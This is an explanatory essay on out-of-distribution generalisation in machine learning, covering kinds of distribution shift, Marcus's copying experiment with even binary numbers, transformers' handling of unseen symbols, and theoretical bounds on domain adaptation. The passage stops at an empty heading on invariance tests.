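# Whether general or trustworthy AI is possible without solving out-of-distribution generalisation

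## What does it mean to go beyond the training data?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to perform well on inputs or tasks unlike the examples it learned from. Those examples are finite and cover only some of the situations the system will encounter in use. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and other researchers argue that AI can be neither general nor trustworthy until it can reliably handle the situations its training examples don't cover. Others think that more data or careful limits on use will be enough. People on both sides use phrases such as "outside the distribution" to mean quite different things, so the dispute is hard to follow without defining some terms.

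### Fitting a function to examples

Training a model means fitting a function to data. Developers collect pairs of inputs and answers, such as photographs of skin lesions and doctors' diagnoses. They choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes those numbers step by step until the function's outputs come close to the recorded answers. Language models learn in the same way, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word or word fragment as the answer.

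A system can match all its training examples without having learned the rule behind them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, illustrates this with addition modulo 5, where the numbers run from 0 to 4 and then start again. If the training examples are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2, a lookup table that stores these sums gets all three right, and so does a function that computes the rule. Only the function gives the correct answer, 1, for the unseen sum 2 + 4. Generalisation means getting such unseen cases right.

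The usual way to measure it is to set aside a random part of the data before training and test the model on that part afterwards. Training and test examples then come from the same probability distribution, the training distribution. Zhao calls this assumption a contract that real use often breaks. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) writes P_tr(X, Y) for the distribution of inputs X and answers Y in training and P_te(X, Y) for their distribution in testing. If the two differ, there is a distribution shift, and a model that fits its training data well may fail badly. An input or task is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is improbable or impossible under the training distribution. The missing sum 2 + 4 is in-distribution because it is just an empty cell in the same table.

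The distinction became pressing when models began to do very well on tests that resembled their training data. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests released in 2018, scores rose from 60–70 to above 90 in less than a year. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers, contrasts that progress with many studies in which top-scoring models relied on shortcuts, or lost accuracy when the text came from a different genre or group of speakers.

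### Kinds of shift

The joint probability of an input and its answer splits into two factors: P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). The first factor is how often each input turns up. The second is how likely each answer is to be right for a given input, and in that sense it describes the task.

In a covariate shift, only the first factor changes. For example, when a speech recogniser trained on Londoners is used by a speaker from Glasgow, the sounds are different but stand for the same words. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives accents, medical images from another hospital's machines and lane markings in another city as examples, and describes shifts as the norm in real use. Hupkes and colleagues describe covariate shift as the easiest of the purely statistical shifts to deal with without further training.

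A change in the mix of subgroups can make a model less accurate even when every group was present in training. Suppose a clinic builds a model from the records of mostly young patients and then takes over the care of a retirement home. The training data included older patients, but so few that errors on their cases barely affected the average error. Some researchers therefore report accuracy on the group for which the model performs worst instead of average accuracy.

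The relation between input and answer can also change. Hupkes and colleagues give the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. A model that learned the first meaning perfectly will get the second wrong, and it is unclear what good generalisation would be, since the same input has two contradictory answers. One remedy is to put the missing context into the input. If the text includes the word "mascara", the contradiction disappears and the input is at most unfamiliar. Papers use different names for this kind of change. Zhao calls it "concept shift" and keeps "label shift" for a change in how common each answer is, as when influenza becomes more frequent in winter while its symptoms stay the same. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for the mascara case.

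Three further kinds of novelty have more to do with the structure of a problem than with frequencies:

- New combinations of familiar parts. A household robot that has learned to fold towels and to stack plates hears the instruction "stack the towels". Handling such cases is compositional generalisation.
- Longer problems. A child who can add three-digit numbers can, with patience, add thirty-digit ones. To test models for this, researchers train them on short sequences and keep the long ones for the test.
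- Wholly new tasks. A system that learned to tell pleased customers from displeased ones receives a tenancy agreement and a request to find the clause about repairs.

Large language models have blurred the distinction between a new task and a new input. A user states the task in ordinary words, so the model receives a new task as more text. Whether the task is new in any deeper sense depends on what the training text contained.

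### Where does the distribution end?

Some inputs are clearly outside the training distribution. If a classifier knows only ten categories of everyday object, none of its labels is correct for a picture of a dinosaur. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) uses this example and contrasts it with a familiar picture that is increasingly distorted. At some level of distortion the picture stops being a normal input, but the data doesn't determine that level, so whoever builds a test set has to choose it.

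Drawing a line at some low probability under the training distribution does not settle which inputs go beyond the training data, even for someone who knows that distribution exactly. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows this for inputs that vary continuously, for which the measure is probability density, meaning probability per unit of volume. Density depends on how the input is described. If a reversible function f turns a description x into another description f(x), the new density at a point equals the old density divided by the factor by which f stretches the space around that point. This can change how an input ranks by likelihood without changing its content. Under mild conditions, some reversible function even makes the density equal everywhere, so that no input counts as less likely than any other.

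A point can also have high density and still be unlike typical samples. In a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with D dimensions, density is greatest at the centre, but when D is large, nearly all samples lie close to a sphere of radius √D around it, so they almost never fall near the centre.

So defining OOD as "improbable under the training distribution" works only if people also choose how to describe the data and where to set the threshold, and they base both choices on their knowledge of the task. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise treating all differences in distribution as the same thing. They separate four meanings of "OOD" and warn that researchers may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made it only in limited cases.

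### Interpolation, extrapolation and the convex hull

Geometry seems to offer a more precise boundary for the training data. If the training examples are dots on a sheet of paper, their convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Interpolation is making predictions for points inside the hull, and extrapolation is making them for points outside it. A common view is that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

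*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that this line is in the wrong place. Real inputs have many more than two dimensions. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784. The paper builds on a 1988 theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion examples. For d = 784, it has more than a hundred digits.

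In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius, so a new point nearly always lies beyond the others in some direction. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already concluded that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the test and training distributions are identical.

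A trained network turns pixels into a more compact internal code, but most test pictures fall outside the hull there too. Balestriero and colleagues used an image-recognition network whose code has 512 numbers per picture. They kept a random selection of those numbers and checked how many test pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. About 90% did with 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Networks still classify such pictures well. If nearly every test picture requires extrapolation, including the easy ones, then being outside the hull cannot be what makes a case hard.

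Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the mathematics but disputed the conclusion that networks always extrapolate. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube takes up three dimensions, but two numbers can locate any point on it. A network's internal code may be curled up in a similar way. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128-number codes of small image classifiers. Between four and eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in that reduced space most test pictures did lie inside the hull. Even there, the hull was a poor guide to errors, and distance to the nearest training examples was a better one. The classifier was more likely to be right about test pictures that were closer to training examples, and this pattern was stronger in the better models.

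The experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs, so they cannot show how a large language model works. They do support the older intuition that these networks depend on how closely new inputs resemble their training data. But resemblance is a matter of degree, and one has to measure it in a space the network has learned. Given both papers' results, the hull is unsuitable for identifying the hard cases, and Balestriero and colleagues end by calling for definitions that track performance better.

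### Several training distributions, mostly out of sight

Foundation models, the large models behind chatbots and similar products, have several training distributions rather than the one assumed so far. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous mixture of text or images, then fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and good responses, and usually adjust it again using people's judgements about which of two responses is better. In *Contextures*, a doctoral dissertation on how pretraining works, Zhai (2025) observes that in practice the pretraining data always differ from the data of the later task.

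Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define OOD separately for each stage in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, which argues more broadly for systems that call on outside tools. An input x is OOD with respect to stage k if it is unlikely, in some specified sense, under that stage's data distribution, for example because its density falls below a threshold τ_k. It is OOD for the whole model if it is OOD for some stage that matters to the task.

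Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format. Pretraining covered plenty of code, but fine-tuning covered instructions in only a handful of standard layouts, so the input is out of distribution only for fine-tuning. If the model fails, it is because it misread the request, and more code in pretraining would probably not help. A question about an event from last week is different because pretraining never supplied the fact. The phrase "in some specified sense" doesn't resolve the earlier difficulties about thresholds and descriptions, but the definition does let us say which part of training failed to prepare the model.

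Judging whether a test goes beyond the training data requires knowing what is in that data, and outsiders rarely do. Wang and colleagues say that pretraining distributions are often only partly observable, or not observable at all, especially for proprietary models. Zhao points out that a model can then look robust merely because a test resembles something in its pretraining mixture. In their review, Hupkes and colleagues used a separate category, "assumed shift", for studies that assume without checking that their test data are new to the model.

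Researchers have found two partial ways around this problem. One is to train a small model from scratch on data they control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with a collection of machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so a story with typos is a clean OOD case. The result is clear but comes from a toy setting. The other way is to estimate how much the test material overlaps with the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both pictures and text, takes its test pictures from the validation part of a photograph collection called COCO, but its overlap estimate covers a companion set of unusual pictures from COCO's training part. It estimates with 95% confidence that, for at least 90% of open models, the training data overlap with that companion set by no more than 5%. The paper then uses this result as a premise in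 its argument about closed models, which is reasonable only if closed companies gathered much the same material as open projects did. Claims that a leading model succeeded or failed "out of distribution" call for similar caution.

### Generality and trust

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but a workable one is a system that can do, or learn to do, the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Trustworthy AI is AI whose users have good grounds to expect it to behave acceptably in the conditions where they use it.

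AGI requires breadth and the ability to learn. People who start a new job meet software, customers and house rules that no teacher prepared them for, and most of them cope within a few weeks. A general system would face an open-ended range of tasks, so some would be new to it unless its developers could somehow cover all human work in advance. A system can meet the definition without being perfect, because people make mistakes too.

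A machine can be trustworthy without being general. One that only reads the amounts on one bank's cheques may deserve complete confidence. Engineers of self-driving vehicles specify an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which they vouch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats every safety claim as conditional on such a domain. A vehicle that stays inside its domain, or detects in time that it is about to leave, may never have to perform well outside it.

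A system could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other. One that could learn any profession might still fail without warning, and its users would have no basis for relying on it. Unlike AGI, trustworthiness also depends on what evidence users have. When a hospital replaces its scanner, a diagnostic model may remain just as accurate, but until somebody checks, the doctors who use it have less reason to believe that it is.

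## Why do some researchers say there can be no AGI or trustworthy AI without it?

Marcus's argument, parts of which other researchers share, runs as follows:

1. The world has a long tail of situations that are each rare but together common, and no training set covers them all.
2. A general system must act acceptably in those situations, and so must a trustworthy one.
3. Systems built with present methods sometimes fail there, and nobody can reliably say in advance when.
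4. So present methods cannot produce a general or trustworthy system.

The first two premises amount to the claim that OOD generalisation is necessary. They concern the world and the meaning of "general" and "trustworthy", so they would apply to a machine of any design. The third premise is that current methods lack OOD generalisation, which a better method could make false. People can accept one claim without the other. An optimist about large language models may agree that OOD generalisation is necessary but expect the next models to have it. An engineer who builds cheque readers may see no need for it, even while agreeing that current methods lack it.

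The "cannot" in the conclusion is also a stronger claim than "do not yet". A system that fails today might succeed with ten times the data, unless its failures come from the way it learns. In a 1998 experiment, Marcus tried to show that they do.

### Copying even numbers

The argument grew out of a dispute about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks of simple, neuron-like units could not by themselves explain thought. They held that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thing can also think related things. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". This is easier to explain if the mind has separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, and rules for combining them, than if it only stores associations between particular inputs and outputs.

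Fodor and Pylyshyn's example rearranges familiar words, but Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, turned to wholly unfamiliar items. People who are told "if glork then frum" and then "glork" infer "frum", although neither word means anything to them. A system that works with variables can do this easily, because a rule about x applies to any value of x. Marcus was criticising psychologists who hoped to explain such abilities without variables, using networks trained on examples.

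The experiment used one of the simplest possible rules, f(x) = x, which returns the input unchanged. The inputs were binary numbers, and the network had one input unit and one output unit for each digit. Marcus trained the network on even numbers, whose last binary digit is 0, and tested it on odd numbers, whose last digit is 1.

*Relations between Variables*, a later book chapter by Marcus (2003), gives a four-digit version. The training examples are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself. People asked about 1111 nearly always answer 1111, but the network generally gives 1110. The original network took ten-digit inputs and had a middle layer of ten "hidden" units. It copied all 1,024 possible inputs correctly when trained on all of them, but when trained only on the even numbers, it turned a row of ten 1s into nine 1s and a 0. Marcus varied the number of hidden units and layers,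 the speed of learning and the order of the examples, but none of these changes helped.

The cause lies in backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, which are the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. For a connection into an output unit, the change after each example is

Δw = η · (t − o) · o(1 − o) · a

Here a is the activity of the unit where the connection starts, o is the output of the unit where it ends, t is the correct value for that output, and η is the learning rate.

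The correct value t for the last output unit is 0 in every training example. Whenever the unit's output o is above 0, t − o is negative, so the weights change in a way that lowers the output. After enough examples, the unit outputs 0 whatever the input.

The last input unit has a different problem because its activity is 0 in every training example. The formula for changing its outgoing connections multiplies by that activity, so the change is always zero and the connections keep their random starting values. When the unit receives a 1 during the test, its signal passes through connections that training never changed.

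The other output units have learned to copy their digits, but this doesn't help the last one, because the formula for adjusting the weight of a connection into an output unit uses only that unit's output and correct value, not those of the other output units. Marcus calls this training independence. The output units are indirectly connected through the hidden layer they share, but training still has to set the weights from that layer to each output unit separately.

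More examples of the same kind would not solve the problem. By this reasoning, a network with one unit per word could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth. Marcus tested this on a small scale with a network that predicts the next word. It learned sentences such as "a rose is a rose", but given "a blicket is a", it did not predict "blicket". Experience with the missing digit in another task didn't help either. Marcus first taught a network to copy all ten-digit numbers, both odd and even, and then taught it to reverse the digits using only even numbers. It did not extend the reversal to odd numbers. Its ability to generalise depended on whether the digit had varied in the examples of that task.

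"Copy the number" and "copy the number but always end in 0" fit the training examples equally well, and Marcus accepts that the network's answer, 1110, is a mathematically sound conclusion from them. The experiment shows that people and this kind of network tend to follow different rules when more than one fits the data.

### Networks that pass the test

*Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) reports four small changes that each make a network choose the human answer in a five-digit version of the task. One was to swap the code, so that the number 0 stood for the digit 1 and the number 1 for the digit 0. The last input unit was then always on during training, and its weights did change. Another turned the five digits into a single ordinary number before learning began. The unmodified network had a squared error of 0.99 on odd numbers, about what one wrong digit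 produces. With any of the four changes, the error fell below 0.0001.

Mitchell and colleagues call the swapped code a "cheap hack" because it would fail if more than one digit stayed fixed in training. They were more interested in convolution, a standard image-recognition technique that applies the same weights at every position. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021), an ordinary network trained on the sixteen even numbers from 0 to 30 got 12% of the odd ones right, averaged over 100 runs. The few successes presumably came from lucky starting weights. A convolutional network got 100%. What it learns about the first four digits also sets its weights for the fifth, so training independence no longer applies.

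This refutes the broad claim that neural networks can't go beyond the features they were trained on. It is weaker evidence against Marcus's underlying complaint, because the researchers knew that all the digits should be treated the same way and built that knowledge in. Mitchell and colleagues found a similar pattern with a model that judged whether one sentence contradicted another. Its accuracy on contradictions fell from 86% to 78% when they reversed the order of the sentences, even though contradiction works in both directions. A version with that symmetry built in scored about 85% either way. In both cases, the problem was easy to fix once someone had noticed which symmetry was missing.

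### Does the diagnosis carry over to transformers?

Unlike Marcus's network, transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and apply the same weights at every place in the text. The digit 1 at the end of a number is therefore the same token as the digit 1 at the start, and the model has already produced it many times. This removes the obstacle that Marcus identified, but it doesn't determine which rule the model will learn. A transformer trained from scratch on only even numbers could still learn to end every answer in 0, since all its examples do.

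There is also direct evidence that transformers can learn to handle variables. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proved that, with enough training data, transformers can learn a large family of abstract relations and apply them to symbols absent from training. It also proved that classical fully connected networks, the type Marcus studied, fail to do this. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), a small transformer with no built-in operation for looking up variables learned to work out their values in short computer programs, and was right on more than 99.9% of held-out programs.

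Recognising a pattern among new symbols is easier than producing a new symbol as the answer. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, traced part of the difficulty to the model's last layer, which holds a list of weights for each token it can produce. They trained transformers on logic problems of the form "If A then B. A. Is B true?" and tested them with symbols held out of training. The output weights of the held-out symbols had become nearly identical, so the model could hardly distinguish them.

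Lazić and colleagues prove that this happens under ordinary gradient descent. At each training step, the distance between the weights of two unseen tokens is at most

(1 − λη + ηr²p)

times what it was before. Here λ is the strength of weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, η is again the learning rate, r is a limit on the size of the model's internal signals, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either unseen token. As the model learns that these tokens never occur, p approaches 0. Once r²p is smaller than λ, the factor is below 1 and the two sets of weights move together at every step.

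This is close to Marcus's last output unit, which learned to stay at 0 because 0 was the correct output in every training example. But Lazić and colleagues got reliable results on unseen symbols by combining three measures: a shortcut that lets the model copy from its input, a greater variety of symbols in training, and freezing or periodically resetting the token weights. The shortcut alone was not enough when a problem contained several unseen symbols.

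Language models rarely meet a completely new token in ordinary use, because an invented word such as "outgorbacheved" is split into familiar fragments. Marcus considered this kind of solution in 1998 and doubted that it could work in general, because some new items would always contain something untrained. It has worked rather well for the spelling of words, with exceptions. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that developers usually build a model's vocabulary separately from its training data, so some tokens rarely or never occur in training. These "glitch tokens" can make a model produce garbled or invented text.

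*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that glitch tokens still exist in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In one example, a model correctly describes an icon library when the user writes "fort awesome", but describes a game about building forts when the user leaves out the space. The researchers tested every token in ten open models by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. On average, about 15% of tokens failed at least one test. That figure overstates the number of untrained tokens, since a model may be bad at spelling for other reasons. The researchers repaired 85% of the faulty tokens by replacing them with familiar pieces of the same text, without changing the model.

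The mechanism Marcus described in 1998 applies to transformers only for tokens that have had little or no training. If large models fail on a wider range of unfamiliar cases, his equations don't explain why.

### The overturned trailer

Marcus's *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* (2024) makes the argument about current AI in general. The fact is that machine learning is bad at outliers, meaning unusual circumstances far from the training examples. His main illustration is a crash involving a driver-assistance system and an overturned double trailer. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that the system had not been trained on pictures of one and that the trailer's lights were in unusual positions. A person would have seen that something big was blocking the road. Marcus wants cars to follow a general rule against running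 into big things, whatever they are and whichever way up they are.

Marcus's other example is the English past tense, which he studied with the psychologist Steven Pinker in the 1990s. People have to remember irregular forms such as "sang", and similar verbs often follow the same pattern. Regular verbs take "-ed", and people apply that rule to verbs they have never heard. They have no difficulty with Pinker's sentence "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev", although its verb resembles no other in English. Neural networks of the period did poorly on unusual verbs, and one that Marcus describes gave "freezled" as the past tense of the made-up verb "frilg". He concludes that the brain uses both similarity and rules, and he wants AI to do the same by combining neural networks with symbolic components.

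The essay ends by claiming that nobody can think AGI is close once they see that outliers have no general solution. The 1998 experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. In that experiment, an input was "outside the training space" if it contained a feature value, such as a 1 in the last position, that never occurred in training. A photograph of an overturned trailer may contain no such value, because the network may have seen each pixel's colour at that spot thousands of times, and only the arrangement is rare. The mathematics of training independence doesn't apply, so Marcus's case has to rest on observed failures. Koopman's explanation of the crash is plausible, but one crash can't show how common such failures are or whether better training would remove them.

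Marcus also applies the argument to trust. In an interview with Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, he says that users can't tell a language model "don't lie" or "don't discriminate" and expect it to obey reliably. These instructions are meant to cover every case, including new ones. A model that has only approximated the behaviour in its training text may follow them in familiar conversations and break them elsewhere.

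### Who agrees with what

The third premise also has support from inside the industry. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that models did well on difficult tests but made strange mistakes in everyday work. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, the model introduces a second one, and when the user complains, it brings back the first.

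Sutskever thinks AI models resemble a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career for a student who also does well but practises for only 100 hours. Sutskever accepts that evolution gives people a head start in sight and movement. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he concludes that people may have a better way of learning.

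Sutskever also connects this to safety. A system has to learn what people value and then act on it in new circumstances, and both steps are fragile. He suggests that both may be examples of unreliable generalisation. If so, generality and trustworthiness depend on the same missing ability.

That is close to Marcus's argument, but Sutskever did not conclude that models need symbolic components. He told Patel that human learning proves a solution exists, that it is probably some principle of machine learning, and that a system able to learn like a person could arrive in five to twenty years. He called the gap between models and people "super obvious" but offered no measurements, so his claim is an expert's judgement of the models of late 2025.

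Sutskever credits Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the convex hull paper, with the observation that people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. LeCun's remedy is to build machines around world models. Sutskever gives the driving example less weight, because a teenager comes to the first lesson with excellent eyesight and years of looking at cars. He is closer to LeCun on robots. He says that they can become dexterous after enormous amounts of simulated practice, but that a robot that picks up a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person does seems far off.

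### How well do the premises hold up?

The world almost certainly has a long tail of rare situations, but a situation that is new in one respect can be familiar in another. When Marcus said in 2018 that deep learning can interpolate but not extrapolate, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied that no method extrapolates. He argued that apparent extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look the same. Mitchell and colleagues answer with the example of Edmond Halley, who in 1705 used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet, although its orbit took twice as long as any that Newton knew.

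The two positions are closer than they sound. Newton's law describes a comet and a planet as the same kind of thing, and "large object in the road" describes both an overturned trailer and a parked lorry. A gap in the training data does harm when the system has no description that covers both the missing situations and the ones it was trained on. We therefore cannot work out how often a system will fail by counting the situations missing from its data.

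The third premise is that failures are unpredictable. Marcus's own experiment fits this poorly, because anyone who knew the training examples and the update formula could have predicted which digit would be wrong. Large models are less predictable because their users don't know what was in the training data, and often couldn't work out the consequences if they did. To a user, "fortawesome" looks like any other name. Tang and colleagues could find the faulty tokens only because a vocabulary is finite and they could test all of it, whereas nobody can make a complete list of road scenes or customer requests.

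An AI system can be trustworthy without succeeding in every unfamiliar case. A self-driving car that can't identify an overturned trailer may still be trustworthy if it slows down and stops. For trustworthy AI, the second premise should therefore require only acceptable behaviour, which often includes failing safely. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because to stop in time the car must still detect that something is in the way, or at least that the scene is abnormal, and this is also a judgement about an unfamiliar input. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example in the fast lane of a motorway.

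Whether AGI needs a "general solution" to outliers depends on how strictly the term is defined. If it means never failing on outliers, people don't have one. Marcus himself describes an experiment in which people pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the researchers secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations. People adjusted their aim near those locations and much less elsewhere, just as a similarity-based learner would. Mitchell and Bowers add that people find the copying task easy because they can see that the input and output consist of the same digits in the same order. If arbitrary symbols replaced the digits and the output order were scrambled, people would find it much harder to extend the pattern to a new symbol.

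Sutskever told Patel that a human is not an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning as they go. A machine could do the same, so it wouldn't have to get every rare case right the first time. It would still have to apply what it learned to slightly different problems, so AGI needs some ability to generalise beyond its training data, but much less than a general solution to outliers.

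## Can generalisation beyond the data be guaranteed at all?

Marcus's claim that outliers have no general solution can be read as a claim about mathematics. Read that way, it is correct, but it applies to every learner, including people and machines with symbolic components. Training examples alone never determine the right answer for an input that isn't among them. Any guarantee needs a further assumption about how new cases resemble old ones, and researchers have worked out what several such assumptions would guarantee.

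### Counting the functions that fit

The addition table modulo 5 has 25 cells. Suppose a learner sees the answers in 20 of them and has to fill in the other five. Each empty cell could hold any of five numbers, so 5^5 = 3,125 complete tables agree with everything the learner has seen, and only one of them is addition. Each number appears in a given empty cell in 625 of these tables, so whatever the learner writes there is right in exactly a fifth of them. Averaged over all 3,125 tables, every learner gets 20% of the empty cells right, the same as random guessing.

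This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all the functions that fit the training data, no learning method does better than any other on inputs it has not seen. But that average weights every function equally, and nearly all of them are jumbles that nobody would expect to meet in practice. Learning is therefore still possible, but a method can beat guessing only if it favours some functions over others and the ones it favours suit the problem. The network and the people in Marcus's copying experiment favoured different functions.

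The count applies to any unseen input, including one from the training distribution. But within that distribution, developers can measure how well a model does without knowing the true function. If they test it on 1,000 randomly chosen examples, the measured error rate will be within about 4.3 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. They can't run this check on a region from which they have no examples.

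Zhao proves that the gap is unavoidable by comparing two possible worlds. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on adults only, then uses it on patients of whom 30% are children. The adults are the same in both worlds, but every child who has the disease in one world is healthy in the other. The training data are identical, so the model is too. Each of its answers about a child is wrong in one of the two worlds, so in at least one world it misdiagnoses 15% or more of all patients. Collecting more data on adults would not help. Doctors would be right to assume that children's bodies work much like adults' bodies, but that assumption does not come from the data.

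### A bound on the error in a new setting

The best-known guarantee replaces "anything could happen" with three quantities. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter that learned from one group of users (the source) and now has to work for a new user (the target). For any filter h that the learning method could produce,

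ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the filter's error rate on the new user's email. The terms on the right are:

- The source error ε_S(h), which is the filter's error rate on the old users' email.
- Half the divergence d(S, T). Take any two filters that the method could produce and compare how often they disagree with each other on old email and on new email. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs of filters.
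- The best joint error λ. For each possible filter, add its error rate on old email to its error rate on new email. λ is the smallest total.

Suppose the filter is wrong on 3% of old email. The pair of filters whose disagreement rate differs most between old and new email disagrees on 4% of old email and 14% of new email, so half the divergence is 10 percentage points. The filter with the lowest combined error is wrong on 1% of old email and 2% of new email, so λ is 3 points. The new user's error rate is then at most 3 + 10 + 3 = 16%, and may be much lower.

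The proof compares h with the best joint filter, h*. On new email, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new email is at most their rate on old email plus half the divergence. On old email, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound.

Nobody needs labels to estimate the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues mark old emails 0 and new emails 1, and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If it does no better than chance, the divergence is zero. If it is right about 55% of each group, half the divergence is 10 points. If it separates the groups perfectly, half the divergence is 100 points and the bound is useless. (Strictly, this second classifier has to come from the set of functions that mark where two filters disagree.)

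The estimate also needs a margin for sampling error, which grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. For a VC dimension of 100, the formula adds about 63 percentage points with 100,000 unlabelled emails from each group, and still adds about 7 points with ten million. Large neural networks are far more flexible than that, so the bound gives no usable figure for them and is more useful as an account of what can go wrong.

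The best joint error λ is the hardest quantity to estimate, because measuring it requires labels from the new setting. For spam it is probably small, since people mostly agree on what spam is. For a sentiment classifier that moves from software reviews to mascara reviews, where "it doesn't run" changes from a complaint to praise, λ could be large, in which case no amount of similarity between the two sets of texts would help.

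### Why similar inputs are not enough

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions about learners that have labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The assumptions are that the two sets of inputs are similar, that some available classifier does well on both, and that the shift is a pure covariate shift, so each input has the same correct label in both settings. If either of the first two fails, the other two cannot guarantee success for any algorithm. Covariate shift may be the easiest kind of shift to handle in practice, but assuming it guarantees very little.

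The same paper examines the popular remedy of giving extra weight to the training examples that look most like the new setting. It proves that there are pairs of problems that look identical to the learner, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and ruins it in the other, so the learner cannot know whether reweighting will help. Zhai similarly concluded that reweighting usually does not work as people expect in foundation models.

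Another remedy is to train a network whose internal code hides which setting an input came from. This makes the divergence small by design, but it can make λ large. For example, a network could give the old users' spam and the new user's ordinary email the same code. The two groups would then look alike and the source error could be zero, yet the filter would discard the new user's ordinary email. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, gives a counterexample of this general kind, in which matching codes and a low source error did not guarantee success.

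Unlabelled data from the new setting have some value. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* proved that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But in some of the cases it studied, most of those examples can be unlabelled data from the new setting, which are often easy to collect.

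### Invariance: cows, camels and grass

Many researchers have turned to a more specific assumption, that some relations in the data stay the same across environments. The standard example is a classifier trained to tell cows from camels on photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The background is an easy clue, so the classifier relies on it and labels a cow on a beach as a camel.

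Two collections of photographs can expose the problem. Suppose they are the same size and each contains equal numbers of cows and camels. The background matches the animal in 90% of the first collection and 80% of the second. The pictures are blurry, so the animal's outline gives the right answer for only 75% of the pictures in each. Ordinary training on the combined pictures favours the background, which is right 85% of the time. In a third collection where only 10% of backgrounds match, a classifier using only the background would be right 10% of the time, while one using the outline would still be right 75% of the time.

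In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) to find features like the outline. Zhao describes the model as having two parts. Φ turns a picture into features, and w turns the features into a prediction. With R_e for the error in collection e, IRM looks for the Φ and w that minimise

Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), on condition that w is the best possible choice for Φ in every collection separately.

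If Φ keeps only the background, the best response to grass is "90% likely to be a cow" in the first collection and "80% likely" in the second. No single w is best in both, so the condition excludes this Φ. If Φ keeps only the outline, the best response is 75% in both collections and the condition holds. The exact condition is hard to enforce in a large network, so developers instead add a penalty that grows when adjusting w for one collection would reduce the error there.

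IRM therefore assumes that whatever stays stable across the training collections will stay stable in the next one. If the background had matched the label in 90% of each collection, it would have counted as stable too.

### How invariance has done in tests

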